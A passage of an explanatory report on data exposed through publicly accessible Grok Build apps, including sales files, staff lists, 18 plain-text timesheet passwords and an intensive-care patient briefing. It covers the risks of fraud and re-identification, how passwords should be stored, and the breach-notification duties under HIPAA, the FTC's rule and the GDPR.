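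Two weeks before Claroc's report, *Your next sales teammate should be a Grok Bot* (Wang, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) described how individual sales reps at SpaceXSI had built bots to research accounts, prepare for meetings and manage their pipelines. Grok Bot is a different product from Grok Build, and nothing connects those bots to the open apps. But staff who build one kind of AI tool to manage their pipeline will probably try another and use the same data in it.

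The sales team later started making shared bots, which the people who know each job best help build and maintain. One prepares price proposals, and another helps review deals with unusual terms. Wang and colleagues present the shared bots as a way to give every rep the same up-to-date knowledge. Sharing could also improve security, because a shared bot has known maintainers who can check its settings, while a rep's private app may have only the rep to check them.

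### What rivals and impostors could do with the sales documents

A competitor would gain most from the territory map. If it showed that SpaceXSI expected to sign a contract with a bank in December, another AI company could offer the bank a lower price in November. SpaceXSI might lose the deal without ever learning that the competitor had seen the map, so this kind of harm is hard to document.

A rival would learn only a limited amount from the map, because anyone selling AI to large companies can guess many of the names on a list of strategic accounts. The stage and value of each deal would be harder to guess, but those details go out of date within weeks, and the press accounts don't say which of them the map showed.

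The advertising proposals could help other buyers as well as rivals. An advertiser who saw that X had offered someone else a discount could ask for the same. A fraudster could do more damage by using the client's name, the amount and the campaign dates to pose as X's salesperson and send the client an invoice with the fraudster's own bank details. The client would be expecting an invoice for about that amount, so it would have little reason to be suspicious.

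Campaign reports contain information about the advertiser, such as what it spent and which ads worked. If a competitor read one, the advertiser would bear the loss, even though it may never have used Grok Build.

The "confidential" marking on the federal proposal was almost certainly an ordinary commercial label, because X wrote the proposal to sell advertising. "Confidential" is also the lowest of the US government's three classification levels, below "Secret" and "Top Secret", but none of the accounts suggests that the app held classified information.

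The internal addresses in the onboarding plan would have helped someone trick a SpaceXSI employee into giving up a password, because a fake sign-in page is more convincing when its address differs from the real one by a single letter. New hires are also good targets because they expect messages about setting up accounts and don't yet know who normally sends them. The addresses by themselves would not have let anyone into the company's systems, assuming those systems have their own sign-ins.

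### Thirty other organisations

The 30 other organisations whose internal data Claroc identified work in fields including construction, energy, health care and defence, according to The Hacker News. Most are large, and six are in the Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest US companies by revenue. 凤凰网 places the six in the Fortune Global 500, a worldwide ranking, but the English and German accounts agree on the US list.

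Six companies are 1.2% of the Fortune 500, a striking share for such a new product. This figure is a minimum because Claroc could count only the companies it recognised.

Claroc does not name the 30, as Cornelißen notes. Finding an organisation's data in an app does not prove that the organisation published it. An employee may have made the app without telling anyone, or a consultant or supplier may have made it with data the organisation had shared for another purpose. Who made the app affects how quickly someone can close it. If a consultant built it in a personal Grok account and has since moved on, the organisation cannot change the access setting itself and has to find the consultant or ask SpaceXSI.

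One of the 30 may have worked for the US Navy. The claim comes from the headline of IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026). It fits The Hacker News' mention of defence, but the examples in the other accounts include no Navy contractor. "Navy contractor data" could mean anything from ship drawings to a contractor's staff holiday calendar, and leaked drawings would be far more serious. The firm might be the contractor whose timesheet app contained passwords, but no account connects the two. Until Claroc or the contractor gives details, the headline is too weak a basis for saying that the apps exposed military information.

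### The Tesla scorecard

The evidence for Tesla is more specific, but it also comes from one outlet. henry reports that an open app showed a scorecard for a Tesla service centre, with 22 technicians' names, their efficiency and their bonuses. The article's headline says that pay and performance at SpaceX and Tesla had been "全曝光" (completely exposed), but the text describes one scorecard and no SpaceX pay data.

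henry presents the scorecard as one of Claroc's findings. The examples that The Hacker News, Popular AI, Cornelißen and 凤凰网 give from the same research do not include it. There is also some tension between a named Tesla scorecard and Cornelißen's statement that Claroc left the 30 organisations unnamed. Perhaps Claroc published a screenshot in which henry recognised the company, or named Tesla somewhere other than in its list of organisations.

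Nobody has said whether Tesla is among the 30. If Claroc attributed the scorecard to Tesla, Tesla should be among them, because the 30 are all the identified organisations other than SpaceXSI and X, and Tesla is part of neither. It would also be one of the six Fortune 500 companies. If the attribution is henry's own, Claroc may not have counted the scorecard under any organisation. The report is plausible, but it needs confirmation from Claroc, Tesla or a second outlet that has seen the app.

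If the scorecard is genuine, its exposure could harm the technicians more than it harms Tesla. A future employer could look up an applicant's efficiency before the interview, and a customer could refuse to let a low-scoring technician work on their car. The bonuses also reveal part of each technician's pay, which colleagues may resent and a recruiter could use to keep an offer low.

Efficiency figures are easy to misread, too. Workshops commonly divide the time allowed for a job by the time the technician took. Someone who finishes a two-hour job in two and a half hours scores

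2 ÷ 2.5 = 80%.

A technician who gets the cars nobody else can fix may score below a colleague who mostly changes tyres. The service centre's manager would know this, but a stranger who found the scorecard would see only names and numbers. henry doesn't say how Tesla calculates the scores, so they may mean something else.

### Hospital staff, firefighters and job applicants

The largest staff record in the press accounts is the hospital group's list of more than 3,500 employees, which visitors could search. The accounts do not say what it contained besides names. Many hospitals publish their doctors' names, so part of the list may already have been public. A full list would also include clerks, cleaners and technicians, who have less reason to expect strangers to find their names.

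Even a list of names and job titles would be useful for fraud. Someone could phone the hospital's IT desk, pretending to be a radiographer on the list who has been locked out before a shift, and ask for a new password. Or they could email the payroll office in an employee's name and ask it to send the next salary to a different bank account. Such tricks usually fail, but with 3,500 names a fraudster can try many times. The list alone does not give access to anything, so they would still have to get past the hospital's checks.

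A violent former partner with no technical skill could type a name into the search function and learn that the person works for the group. For that employee, this could be worse than any fraud.

A fire department's shift board showed live information, so a visitor could check it every day. Firefighters' names are often public, but the board also let visitors see who was on duty that night and guess whose home may be empty or whose family may be alone. It could also have shown when a station was short of staff. It is unknown whether visitors could change the shifts. If so, a prank could have left a fire engine without a driver.

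Other apps exposed job applicants' names and email addresses. Someone could pose as the employer, email an applicant a job offer and ask for a copy of their passport or a payment for training. Applicants are waiting for an email like this. The exposure could also harm them if their current employer found out that they were looking for other work.

Job applicants can do little to prevent this, because they have no say in whether someone at the employer pastes their details into a Grok chat. The firefighters and hospital employees were probably in the same position, although they might have noticed that a tool they used at work opened without a sign-in.

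### Eighteen passwords in a timesheet

A contractor's timesheet app offered the most direct route to further harm. Its code contained the passwords for all 18 accounts in plain text, and according to henry, any visitor to the page could download the script that held them.

A web page runs on the visitor's own device, so the browser has to download its text, layout and the scripts that make the buttons work. The visitor can read this code with a menu command in desktop browsers, which programmers use to find mistakes. Compressing the code or giving its parts meaningless names makes it harder to read, but a password in the code has to remain intact so that the page can compare it with what the visitor types.

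Phone apps have the same weakness. *That AI you confide in may be an open book*, security vendor Oversecured's audit of AI companion apps on Google Play, found keys to developers' cloud services in the apps' code. One chatbot's code contained credentials for both OpenAI and Google Cloud. Reading them required decompiling the app, which means turning the finished program back into readable code, whereas a web app's code can be read with little more than a browser.

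It is easy to see how a timesheet could end up like this. Suppose Nadia, the fictional office manager with the removals planner, asks for a timesheet and pastes in a password for each of her eleven drivers. The simplest code that appears to work would be:

```
send this list to the browser:
    each driver's name and password

when someone types a name and password:
    if they match the list:
        show the timesheet
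    otherwise:
        refuse
```

Nadia tests it with a correct password and a wrong one, and it responds correctly to both. But the browser checks the password, so every visitor's browser receives the list before the visitor types anything. The press accounts don't include the contractor's actual code, which may have looked different.

The password check has to run on the server, as with the customer list in Claroc's test. If it runs in the browser, visitors can change their own copy of the script so that it always lets them in, even if the passwords have been removed from it.

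### How an app should store and check passwords

A server can check a password without keeping it. When a driver chooses one, the server puts it through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a jumble of fixed length and that nobody has a practical way to reverse. The server keeps only the jumble, called the hash. It also adds a salt, a random string that is different for each driver:

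```
when a driver chooses a password:
    make a random salt
    store the salt and hash(salt + password)

when someone tries to sign in:
    the browser sends the name and password to the server
    the server calculates hash(salt + typed password)
    if the result equals the stored hash:
        send that driver's hours
    otherwise:
        refuse, and allow only a few more attempts
```

The name and password are sent over an encrypted connection, and everything else runs on the server. The salt gives two drivers who both chose "football" different hashes, so cracking one doesn't reveal the other and a thief has to attack each account separately.

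The choice of hash function matters if someone steals the stored hashes. The thief can guess a password, calculate its hash and compare it with the stolen ones, as fast as their computer allows. Functions made for passwords, such as bcrypt and Argon2, are deliberately slow. A delay of a tenth of a second makes no difference to a driver who signs in once a day, but it greatly slows a thief who needs billions of guesses.

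This example assumes that a thief can make 10 billion guesses a second against a fast function and ten against a slow one. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible passwords of eight lower-case letters.

| How the server keeps the password | Time to try every eight-letter password | Time to try the 10,000 most common passwords |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | No guessing needed | No guessing needed |
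| Fast hash | 21 seconds | Far less than a second |
| Slow hash | About 660 years | 17 minutes |

A thief with a thousand computers would cut the 660 years to about eight months. The last column is more worrying for a small firm, because people tend to choose common passwords, and a slow hash protects a password like "football" for minutes at most. The server should therefore reject common passwords when people try to set them.

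Nadia would do better not to store passwords. Her drivers could sign in with their existing accounts from Google or another provider, which would check the passwords. The app would then only have to check whether the person is on the team, the step Grok got wrong in Claroc's test app. Cornelißen reports that Claroc recommends organisations test sign-ins with an outsider's account and search their apps' scripts for names, email addresses and passwords.

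### What someone could do with the 18 passwords

If the passwords worked, which is unknown, an outsider could have signed in to the timesheet as an employee and changed that employee's hours. The employee might have lost pay, or their boss might have accused them of claiming time they had not worked.

A greater danger is that people reuse passwords. Someone who has a worker's name and password can use software to try them automatically on email services, shops and banks. Email accounts are the most valuable because whoever controls one can usually reset the worker's other passwords. A second sign-in step, such as a code sent to the worker's phone, would stop many of these attempts.

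Reporters didn't say whether the workers chose their own timesheet passwords or the contractor assigned each of them a short code. If the workers chose their own, some almost certainly used the same passwords elsewhere, and a thief could try them there. An assigned code would probably work only on the timesheet.

Closing the app would stop new visitors from reading the passwords, but anyone who had already saved the script would still have them. The contractor would have to replace all 18 and tell the workers to change any they had reused elsewhere.

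## Patient records in the open apps

The best-documented medical record in the open apps is a briefing on one intensive-care patient. The fullest description, by henry, says it contained lab results, imaging and the patient's ventilator status. An article on the Israeli news site ynet, *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* (קאהאן, 2026), mentions lab results and ventilation but not imaging. The German accounts mention only lab results.

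The Hacker News specifies "a single patient", and the other detailed accounts agree, but some outlets' wording suggests more than one. *35,000 Grok Apps Accessible Without Login* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) refers to "patient records", and Radar Digital to "medical records". These plurals may not mean several patients, since one patient's blood tests and scans are several records. Translation can also make one patient seem like several, because the Chinese word for "patient" usually has the same form in the singular and the plural.

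There may have been more medical apps than this one. The examples Claroc gave reporters don't include a count of medical apps. As a purely hypothetical illustration, if one in twenty of the 650 to 800 apps with private data had been medical, there would have been 33 to 40 medical apps.

### Whose briefing it was

None of the reporters mentions a name, a date of birth, a hospital or an admission date. That is weak evidence that the app lacked them, because Claroc had good reason not to publish such details. A briefing that hospital staff actually used would normally need a name, or at least a bed number, to keep them from treating the wrong patient.

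The patient may be a woman. In the German accounts, Cornelißen writes "Patientin", which means a female patient, while Januschewsky writes "Patient", which can mean a man or a patient of either sex. Cornelißen may have based the feminine form on Claroc's report, or may alternate between the two forms, as some German writers do.

It is also unknown who made the app. A doctor or nurse could have built it to hand the patient over to the next shift. Cornelißen and קאהאן both say the document came from an intensive-care unit, which would fit that explanation, but they may only have been translating "intensive care briefing".

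A relative could also have made the app. Many hospitals let patients and their families see test results online, and anyone at the bedside can see a ventilator. A daughter might paste her father's results into Grok to have them explained, then publish a page so that her brothers can follow his progress. An app about one patient suits a family better than a ward, where staff would want every bed on one screen.

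The patient might be fictional. Teachers use invented cases to train nurses and doctors, and a convincing one would include lab values and ventilator settings. Claroc evidently believed the briefing described a real patient. No reporter questions that, but none describes how Claroc checked.

Who made the page affects how researchers can get the app closed. A hospital has a switchboard and probably a privacy officer whom researchers can contact. If the daughter made the page and left her name off it, only SpaceXSI may know whom to contact.

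### The 3,784 medical exams

The IBTimes UK headline about a Navy contractor also mentions a much larger medical exposure of 3,784 "medical exams", a phrase that could mean several things.

| Possible meaning | What the app might have held | Whose data it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Health checks for work | Names, exam dates, hearing or lung results, fitness for the job | Employees and job applicants |
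| Examinations of patients | Names, scans or tests, findings | Patients |
| Tests for medical students | Questions, answers, scores | Students, and no health data at all |

The exams in the headline were most likely health checks for work. IBTimes UK summarises its article as being about "sensitive worker, corporate, and SpaceXSI-linked information" and lists "employee records" among its keywords. Neither the summary nor the keywords mention patients. Defence contractors and shipyards also have reason to keep such records, because their workers may need regular hearing and lung checks. The exams and the contractor's data may have come from the same app, although the headline doesn't connect them.

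The Hacker News, Popular AI, henry, קאהאן, Cornelißen and Januschewsky all omit the figure. If Claroc had found thousands of patients' examinations, it would be odd for all six accounts to use a briefing on one person as their medical example. The omission would be less surprising if Claroc had found a contractor's list of health checks.

henry may be referring to the same app in a joke about people who keep their "体检报告" in vibe-coded apps. The term means check-up reports, including the ones employers ask for. But henry's list of examples contains no such app, so the joke may just be a loose reference to the intensive-care briefing.

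An exact number like 3,784 probably came from a specific source, such as a total on a dashboard. It would count exams rather than people, so if each worker had been examined three times, it would cover about 1,260 workers. The figure should not be added to the known patient data until Claroc or a second outlet confirms it and describes the fields.

Records of workers' medical exams would be sensitive even without a diagnosis. Colleagues who saw a crane operator listed as "unfit for work at height" might suspect epilepsy or a drinking problem, when the cause could be an ear infection.

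### Why removing a name may not be enough

Whoever made the intensive-care briefing may have left out the patient's name and considered the briefing anonymous. But the patient could still be identified if few other people fit the remaining details.

Take an invented briefing on a 43-year-old who entered Elmbridge General, a fictional hospital, on 3 March with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can stop a person breathing. Assume that Elmbridge admits 1,200 people a year to intensive care and the whole country admits 200,000. Assume also that 1% of these patients are 43 and that one in a thousand has the syndrome. The expected number of other patients who fit the hospital, date, age and condition is then

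1,200 × 1/365 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 ≈ 0.00003.

This assumes the details are unrelated, which is not quite true, since some diseases are more common at certain ages. But the error would have to be enormous to change the result.

| Details left in the briefing | Other patients expected to fit |
|---|---|
| Hospital | 1,200 |
| Hospital and admission date | 3.3 |
| Hospital, admission date and age | 0.03 |
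| Hospital, admission date, age and condition | 0.00003 |
| Hospital, month, age in tens and condition | 0.01 |
| Age and condition only, anywhere in the country | 2 |

By the third row, before the disease is mentioned, there is only about a 3% chance that anyone else fits. Making the details vaguer doesn't help much when the disease is rare. With only the month and "in their forties", the chance of another match is about 1%, assuming that a tenth of patients are in that age group. Deleting the hospital and the date leaves two other candidates in the country, and knowing the patient's sex would probably rule out one of them.

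Even if an unnamed record fits only one person, a reader needs other information to identify the patient. A colleague may remember that the patient collapsed on 3 March, or a neighbour may have seen a fundraising page that names the hospital. A stranger would have to search for such clues. The people who could most easily recognise the patient are therefore people whose opinion the patient is likely to care about, such as an employer or a former partner.

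Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, showed in 1997 that people can be identified from real medical records even when their names have been removed. Massachusetts had released data on state employees' hospital visits without their names. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and identified the governor's record by matching date of birth, sex and postcode across the two datasets.

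Lab results and images can also reveal a patient's diagnosis or identity. A test for the amount of HIV in the blood suggests that the patient has HIV, even if someone has deleted the diagnosis. Hospital scan files often carry the patient's name and date of birth in hidden fields, and software can reconstruct a recognisable face from some detailed head scans. henry doesn't specify whether the briefing contained the images or only described them.

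The X banner and address of an app built with Grok Build can also help identify a patient. The banner shows the creator's handle, which may include the family's surname if a relative made the app. Grok suggests four random words for the address, but a creator who chose something else may have included the patient's name, which passive DNS archives would preserve.

### How exposure can harm a patient

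A patient cannot change a diagnosis the way the contractor with the timesheet could change 18 passwords in an afternoon. Some details in an intensive-care briefing, such as a potassium level, are of little interest a month later, but the reason for admission stays sensitive for longer. An employer who reads that a patient was admitted after an overdose or a suicide attempt could treat that person differently for years.

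An exposed record can also affect the patient's relatives. Some cardiac arrests result from an inherited disease of the heart muscle, and in its common form each child of a patient has a 50% chance of carrying the gene. Anyone who reads a briefing that names the disease learns that the patient's children may be carriers, which the children may not know.

The patient in the briefing probably had no part in creating the page. Doctors often sedate people on ventilators, so the patient may have been unconscious when someone pasted the results into Grok. The job applicants in the other open apps at least knew that an employer had their details, but an intensive-care patient may never learn that the page existed.

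No source documents any misuse of the briefing, but only a few weeks have passed, and misuse can take years to come to light. In 2018, a hacker copied the patient database of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company that had left it poorly protected on the internet. The database covered about 33,000 people. Most of them learned of the theft two years later, when they received emails demanding about €200 in bitcoin to keep their therapy notes private. The hacker had already published some of the notes by then.

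That is an extreme case, and a poor guide to how often exposed records lead to harm. Extortion looked profitable because there were thousands of patients to threaten, and a criminal could get much less from one briefing. The greater danger is someone who knows the family, or a fraudster who phones them. A caller who can describe this morning's scan will sound like someone from the hospital, and a frightened relative might pay for a "treatment" that the insurer supposedly won't cover.

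Less visible harm is hard to study. A patient who doesn't get a job rarely learns that the manager had read about their illness, because the manager has no reason to mention it. Extortion cases are easier to count because the criminal has to contact the victim.

Exposure could also harm the patient's treatment. If the briefing let visitors change data, as Claroc's test contact list did, and if staff relied on it, a stranger could have altered a lab value and caused a doctor to give the wrong dose. Nobody knows whether visitors could change the briefing or whether staff relied on it, and hospital staff should check doses against the official record anyway.

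### Why clinical staff build their own tools

Suppose Amir, a junior doctor, has to hand over twelve intensive-care patients at eight every morning. The hospital's record system shows blood tests on one screen, scans on another and ventilator settings on a third, so he spends the last hour of each night copying them onto a sheet of paper. He could ask the IT department to change the system, but it has a long queue of requests, while Grok can build a page with everything in one place before his shift ends.

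Amir would be trying to make the handover safer, and the page might do that, because a typed summary is easier to read than handwriting at the end of a night shift. The problem is that hospital staff would need to enter real patients' information from the first day for the page to be useful.

The open setting, "Anyone with the link", also suits hospital work because it gives the whole team access at once. Agency nurses may work on a ward for only one night, so a list of invited users would be out of date within days. Staff share computers and often wear gloves, which makes every extra sign-in a nuisance.

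Choosing "Only you" would have kept strangers out, but Amir would already have given the patients' details to SpaceXSI by pasting them into the chat. A hospital that has not approved Grok probably has no agreement with SpaceXSI on how long the company may keep such text or how it may use it.

The open apps can't show how many clinicians do this, because a relative may have made the intensive-care briefing and a supplier could have made the hospital group's staff list.

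If a hospital only bans such tools, Amir still has the sheet of paper and the same hour of copying. Some colleagues would obey, but others would keep using their phones without mentioning it, which would make the apps harder to find. The hospital could instead give staff an approved builder that requires a hospital sign-in and checks who is working on the ward. Amir could then test the handover page with twelve invented patients, and someone from IT could try to open it with an outsider's account before anyone enters a real name.

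## What health-privacy and data-protection law requires

If Amir, the fictional junior doctor with the handover page, worked in Ohio, his hospital would have at most 60 days to tell patients that strangers could read their results. If he worked in Hamburg, the hospital would normally have to inform a regulator within 72 hours. If a patient's daughter had made the page at home in Ohio, US health-privacy law would probably not require anyone to do anything.

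Which rules apply to a particular app depends on who made it, for whom and in which country. Claroc has not named the 30 organisations, and nobody has said who made the intensive-care briefing, but four sets of rules are the most likely to apply.

| Law | Who has to give notice | Data it covers | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA (US) | Health insurers, hospitals and most doctors | Identifiable patient data | 60 days to tell patients |
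| FTC Health Breach Notification Rule (US) | Makers of health-record apps outside HIPAA | Health records kept for the person they describe | 60 days to tell users |
| GDPR (EU) | Whoever decides why and how to use the data | Any personal data | 72 hours to tell the regulator |
| California Civil Code | Businesses that own or license residents' data | Names with certain other details, or usernames with passwords | 30 days to tell residents |

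### Hospitals, employers and HIPAA

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) applies to "covered entities", which are health insurers, billing clearinghouses and any doctor or hospital that sends insurance claims electronically. It protects health information that could identify a patient, but not the records a hospital keeps as an employer. HIPAA therefore probably does not cover the list of more than 3,500 hospital employees.

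The same distinction matters for the 3,784 "medical exams" in the IBTimes UK headline. If a Navy contractor held the results as the workers' employer, HIPAA would not cover its copies, though it would cover the examining clinic's. The Americans with Disabilities Act would separately require the contractor to keep the results confidential and apart from ordinary personnel files.

HIPAA also applies to some companies that covered entities hire. Under 2016 guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the law, a cloud provider becomes a "business associate" when a covered entity hires it to store or process patient data (Mintz, *HHS Publishes Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing*, 2016). The two then need a contract, called a business associate agreement, that limits what the provider may do with the data and requires it to report breaches.

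Hogan Lovells' *New HHS Guidance Makes Clear HIPAA Applies in the Cloud* explains that a cloud provider storing patient data must follow HIPAA even if it has not signed a contract. A provider that did not know it held such data has a defence only if it corrects the problem essentially as soon as it knows or should know about it.

If a hospital bought Grok for its staff and they put patient data into it, SpaceXSI would be a business associate. If Amir used a personal account, SpaceXSI could argue that the hospital never hired it. That argument would not help the hospital, because Amir would then have given patient data to an outside company without an agreement.

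Password Protected's *Cloud Hosts Are Business Associates Under HIPAA Security Rule* (2016) mentions a $2.7 million settlement with an organisation that had stored patient data on a cloud server without an agreement. This matches HHS's July 2016 settlement with Oregon Health & Science University, where trainee doctors had kept patient lists in online spreadsheets so that colleagues knew who was on the ward. Amir's page would have much the same purpose. The settlement also covered stolen laptops, so only part of the sum was for the spreadsheets.

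### Whether SpaceXSI offers a contract for Grok Build

SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs* say the company can support a customer's HIPAA duties "under some circumstances". The customer fills in a questionnaire, which SpaceXSI reviews. The FAQs are for businesses that use the API, which lets programmers put Grok into their own software, and do not mention the app builder.

BAA Atlas' *AI tools that sign a HIPAA BAA (2026)* (2026), an online directory of business associate agreements, listed none for consumer Grok in June 2026. According to its entry for enterprise customers, patient data may go only through a version of the API with "zero data retention". The directory is a secondary source, and the entry is older than the app builder.

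If that condition still applies, it rules out an app like Amir's. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for enterprise customers define zero retention as deleting the content once Grok has delivered its answer, or within an hour of completing the request. A handover page has to keep patients' results until at least the next shift. A hospital could therefore have a signed agreement with SpaceXSI and still not be allowed to run the page on grok.me.

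If Amir used a personal account, he would have accepted SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026). Users who accept these terms promise that they have every permission and consent needed for what they enter, and agree to cover SpaceXSI's costs if someone makes a claim over it. If he signed up with his work email address and the hospital had an enterprise subscription, SpaceXSI could link his account to that subscription. The hospital's administrator could then control the account, and might be able to close the page without Amir's help.

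### The breach test for an employee's page

HIPAA's definition of a breach is in eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions* (2026), part of the US government's online edition of federal regulations. The text in force on 11 August 2026 dates from 2013.

If a hospital employee made the briefing about a real patient, pasting the results into Grok without an agreement and publishing them to anyone with the link would each be a disclosure that HIPAA does not permit. The regulation presumes that such a disclosure is a breach unless the hospital shows, considering at least four factors, a low probability that the information was compromised.

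| Factor | What would count against the hospital | What could help it |
|---|---|---|
| The data, and how easily it identifies the patient | Lab results and ventilator status, with a name or a rare diagnosis | No name, dates, record number or unusual details |
| Who received it | Possibly anyone on the internet | Evidence that Claroc was the only outsider |
| Whether someone actually acquired or viewed it | Claroc viewed it | Complete logs with no other outside visitors |
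| How far the hospital has reduced the risk | The page stayed open after the hospital knew | The hospital closed the page, and Claroc confirmed in writing that it had deleted its copies |

Even if the employee deleted the patient's name, HIPAA would still cover the briefing. One way to make a record anonymous under the law is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including record numbers and exact admission dates. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what remains.

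The regulation has three exceptions: a hospital worker opens a record by mistake and in good faith, someone accidentally discloses information to a colleague when both have permission to see patient data, or information reaches an outsider who could not reasonably have kept it. None of these covers a web page that any visitor can save.

Recent cases suggest that hospitals notify patients even when the data went only to an AI service. Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients and offered credit monitoring after a worker uploaded their data to an unapproved tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*). In a smaller case in Washington State, an employee of a mental-health facility used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries that included names, diagnoses and medication, and the state wrote to the families of 12 patients (*AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機*,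 2026, on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞).

Weill Cornell Medicine in New York made an incident public even though the data contained no names. Stempniak (2026) reported in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that the institution learned on 6 September 2026 that patient information had gone into AI tools during radiology research. According to 蕃新聞, the information included record numbers, exam dates and clinical details. None of the three accounts mentions a page that strangers could open. Such a page would strengthen the case for notifying patients.

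### Whether Claroc's visit counts, and what logs could prove

HIPAA's good-faith exception covers only people who work for the hospital or its business associate, or who act under their authority. As far as anyone has reported, Claroc did neither, so its visit to the briefing would count as access by an unauthorised person, even if Claroc meant well.

That does not settle whether the hospital has to notify the patient. A security company that promises in writing to delete its copies poses much less risk than an extortionist, and the hospital can consider this under the second and fourth factors. If it could prove that Claroc was the only outsider to see the page, it might show a low probability of compromise.

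The proof would have to come from access logs that cover the whole time from publication until the page closed and include requests for both the page and the stored records. An open app does not identify its visitors, so the logs may contain little more than times and IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.

A hospital's log might show 240 visits. The hospital recognises 228 as coming from its own network, staff confirm that nine more came from their phones, and Claroc confirms that two were its own. The remaining visit came from a rented server in another country and could have been a link preview or a stranger. The hospital has the burden of proof, so if it cannot explain that visit, notifying the patient is the safer course.

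A hospital that has no contract with SpaceXSI may struggle to get the log, because SpaceXSI would hold it and the hospital has no obvious right to demand a copy. If SpaceXSI had not kept a log, the hospital would find it very difficult to overcome the presumption of a breach.

### Sixty days and 500 people

*Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (eCFR, 2026) requires a hospital to notify patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 calendar days of discovering the breach, so a hospital that waits until the last day without a reason would break the rule.

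Cornelißen reports that Claroc began writing to the affected organisations on 10 November. If the hospital discovered the breach that day, its 60-day deadline is 9 January 2027. But the 60 days start as soon as any member of its workforce, other than the person who committed the breach, knows of it. If a nurse realised in September that strangers could open the briefing, the deadline passed before December.

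The notification period also starts if the hospital would have known of the breach by exercising reasonable diligence. In a HIPAA Journal survey cited by 蕃新聞, 40% of hospital employees had noticed colleagues using unapproved AI tools, and 20% admitted using one. A hospital that has never looked for such tools may struggle to argue that it could not have known.

The notice normally goes by first-class mail and must explain in plain language what happened, what kinds of information were involved and how patients can protect themselves. If an intensive-care patient has since died, the hospital writes to the next of kin or personal representative, provided it has their address.

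If a breach affects fewer than 500 people, the hospital must report it to HHS within 60 days of the end of the calendar year in which it discovered the breach. If it affects 500 or more, the hospital must notify HHS at the same time as the patients. If more than 500 of those patients live in one state, it must also notify prominent media there. A briefing on one patient would fall far below these thresholds. The 3,784 exams would probably exceed them, if HIPAA covers the exams at all, because fewer than 500 people would have to average more than seven exams each.

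### If a relative made the page

HIPAA does not apply to families. A hospital may give a patient's results to the patient, and often to relatives involved in the patient's care, but HIPAA does not govern what they do with the results. If a daughter pasted her father's results into Grok and published them for her brothers, neither she nor the hospital would have to send a HIPAA notice. SpaceXSI would not be a business associate either, because it would be working for her rather than the hospital.

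The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has a separate rule for some health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. According to HHS's *Breach Notification Rule*, the FTC's requirements are similar to HHS's own and apply to vendors of personal health records and their service providers. A personal health record is an electronic record that can draw on several sources and is managed mainly for the person it describes.

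The daughter is not a vendor, because she offers no health-record service. SpaceXSI's status is less clear, because it hosts the page and Grok Build's connectors can bring in data from elsewhere. But it offers a general tool for making apps rather than a place to keep medical records. The rule therefore probably does not apply to a page like the daughter's.

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule would be more likely to apply if a creator published a diabetes diary where users could record meals and import readings from a glucose sensor. The creator would then be the vendor under the rule, and SpaceXSI could be the service provider that has to report a breach to the creator. If strangers could read other users' diaries, the creator would have 60 days to notify the affected users. If 500 or more people were affected, the creator would have to notify the FTC at the same time.

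The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule can apply even when no hacker is involved. The FTC first enforced it in 2023, against GoodRx, a service for finding cheaper medicines, because GoodRx had shared users' health information with advertising companies without the users' permission.

The FTC can also act against unfair business practices when no health record is involved, and it has treated a default setting as an unfair practice. In 2011, it brought a case against FrostWire, whose phone app shared users' existing photos and other files with strangers by default. FrostWire settled and agreed to stop using such defaults. Unlike FrostWire's users, people who build apps with Grok Build choose to publish each one, so the FTC would have to argue that the open setting still misled them or caused harm they could not reasonably avoid.

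### The GDPR and its 72 hours

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply to an app made by an organisation for its work in the EU. It can also apply to companies elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there. Unlike HIPAA, it protects any information about an identifiable person, so it would cover a European hospital's staff list as well as its patients' results.

Under Article 4 of the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads, even by accident, to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. If a company meant to share a staff list only with colleagues but left it open to the internet, Claroc's visit alone would be strong evidence of a breach. If the company had deliberately made the list public, it might have broken other parts of the GDPR without a security breach.

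Health data is one of the "special categories" in Article 9, which organisations may use only under listed exceptions. A hospital may use lab results to treat a patient, but that exception does not cover publishing them. The daughter could rely on her father's explicit consent, but he cannot give it while sedated.

The controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use the data, is responsible for reporting a breach. Under Article 33, it must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A hospital that read Claroc's message at three o'clock on Tuesday, 10 November, and confirmed the breach immediately would have had until the same time on Friday. It could have sent a short notice first and added details later.

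The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend this deadline to 96 hours and require notice only when the risk is high. A year later, Cornelißen still gave the deadline as 72 hours.

Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. A named patient's intensive-care briefing would almost certainly meet that standard, and so would the 18 plain-text passwords if any of them worked. A notice to the regulator might be enough for a list of hospital employees' names and job titles, although an employee hiding from a violent former partner could be at high risk.

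A relative in the EU could have duties that an American relative would not. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, but in 2003 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same exemption in an older law narrowly. Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer, had published a web page about her colleagues that mentioned one woman's injured foot. The court held that the injury was health data and that the exemption did not cover a page accessible to an indefinite number of people. A daughter in Sweden who left her father's briefing publicly accessible could therefore be a controller, even if she intended it only for her brothers, though a regulator would probably just ask her to take it down.

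### Whether the open default breaks Article 25(2)

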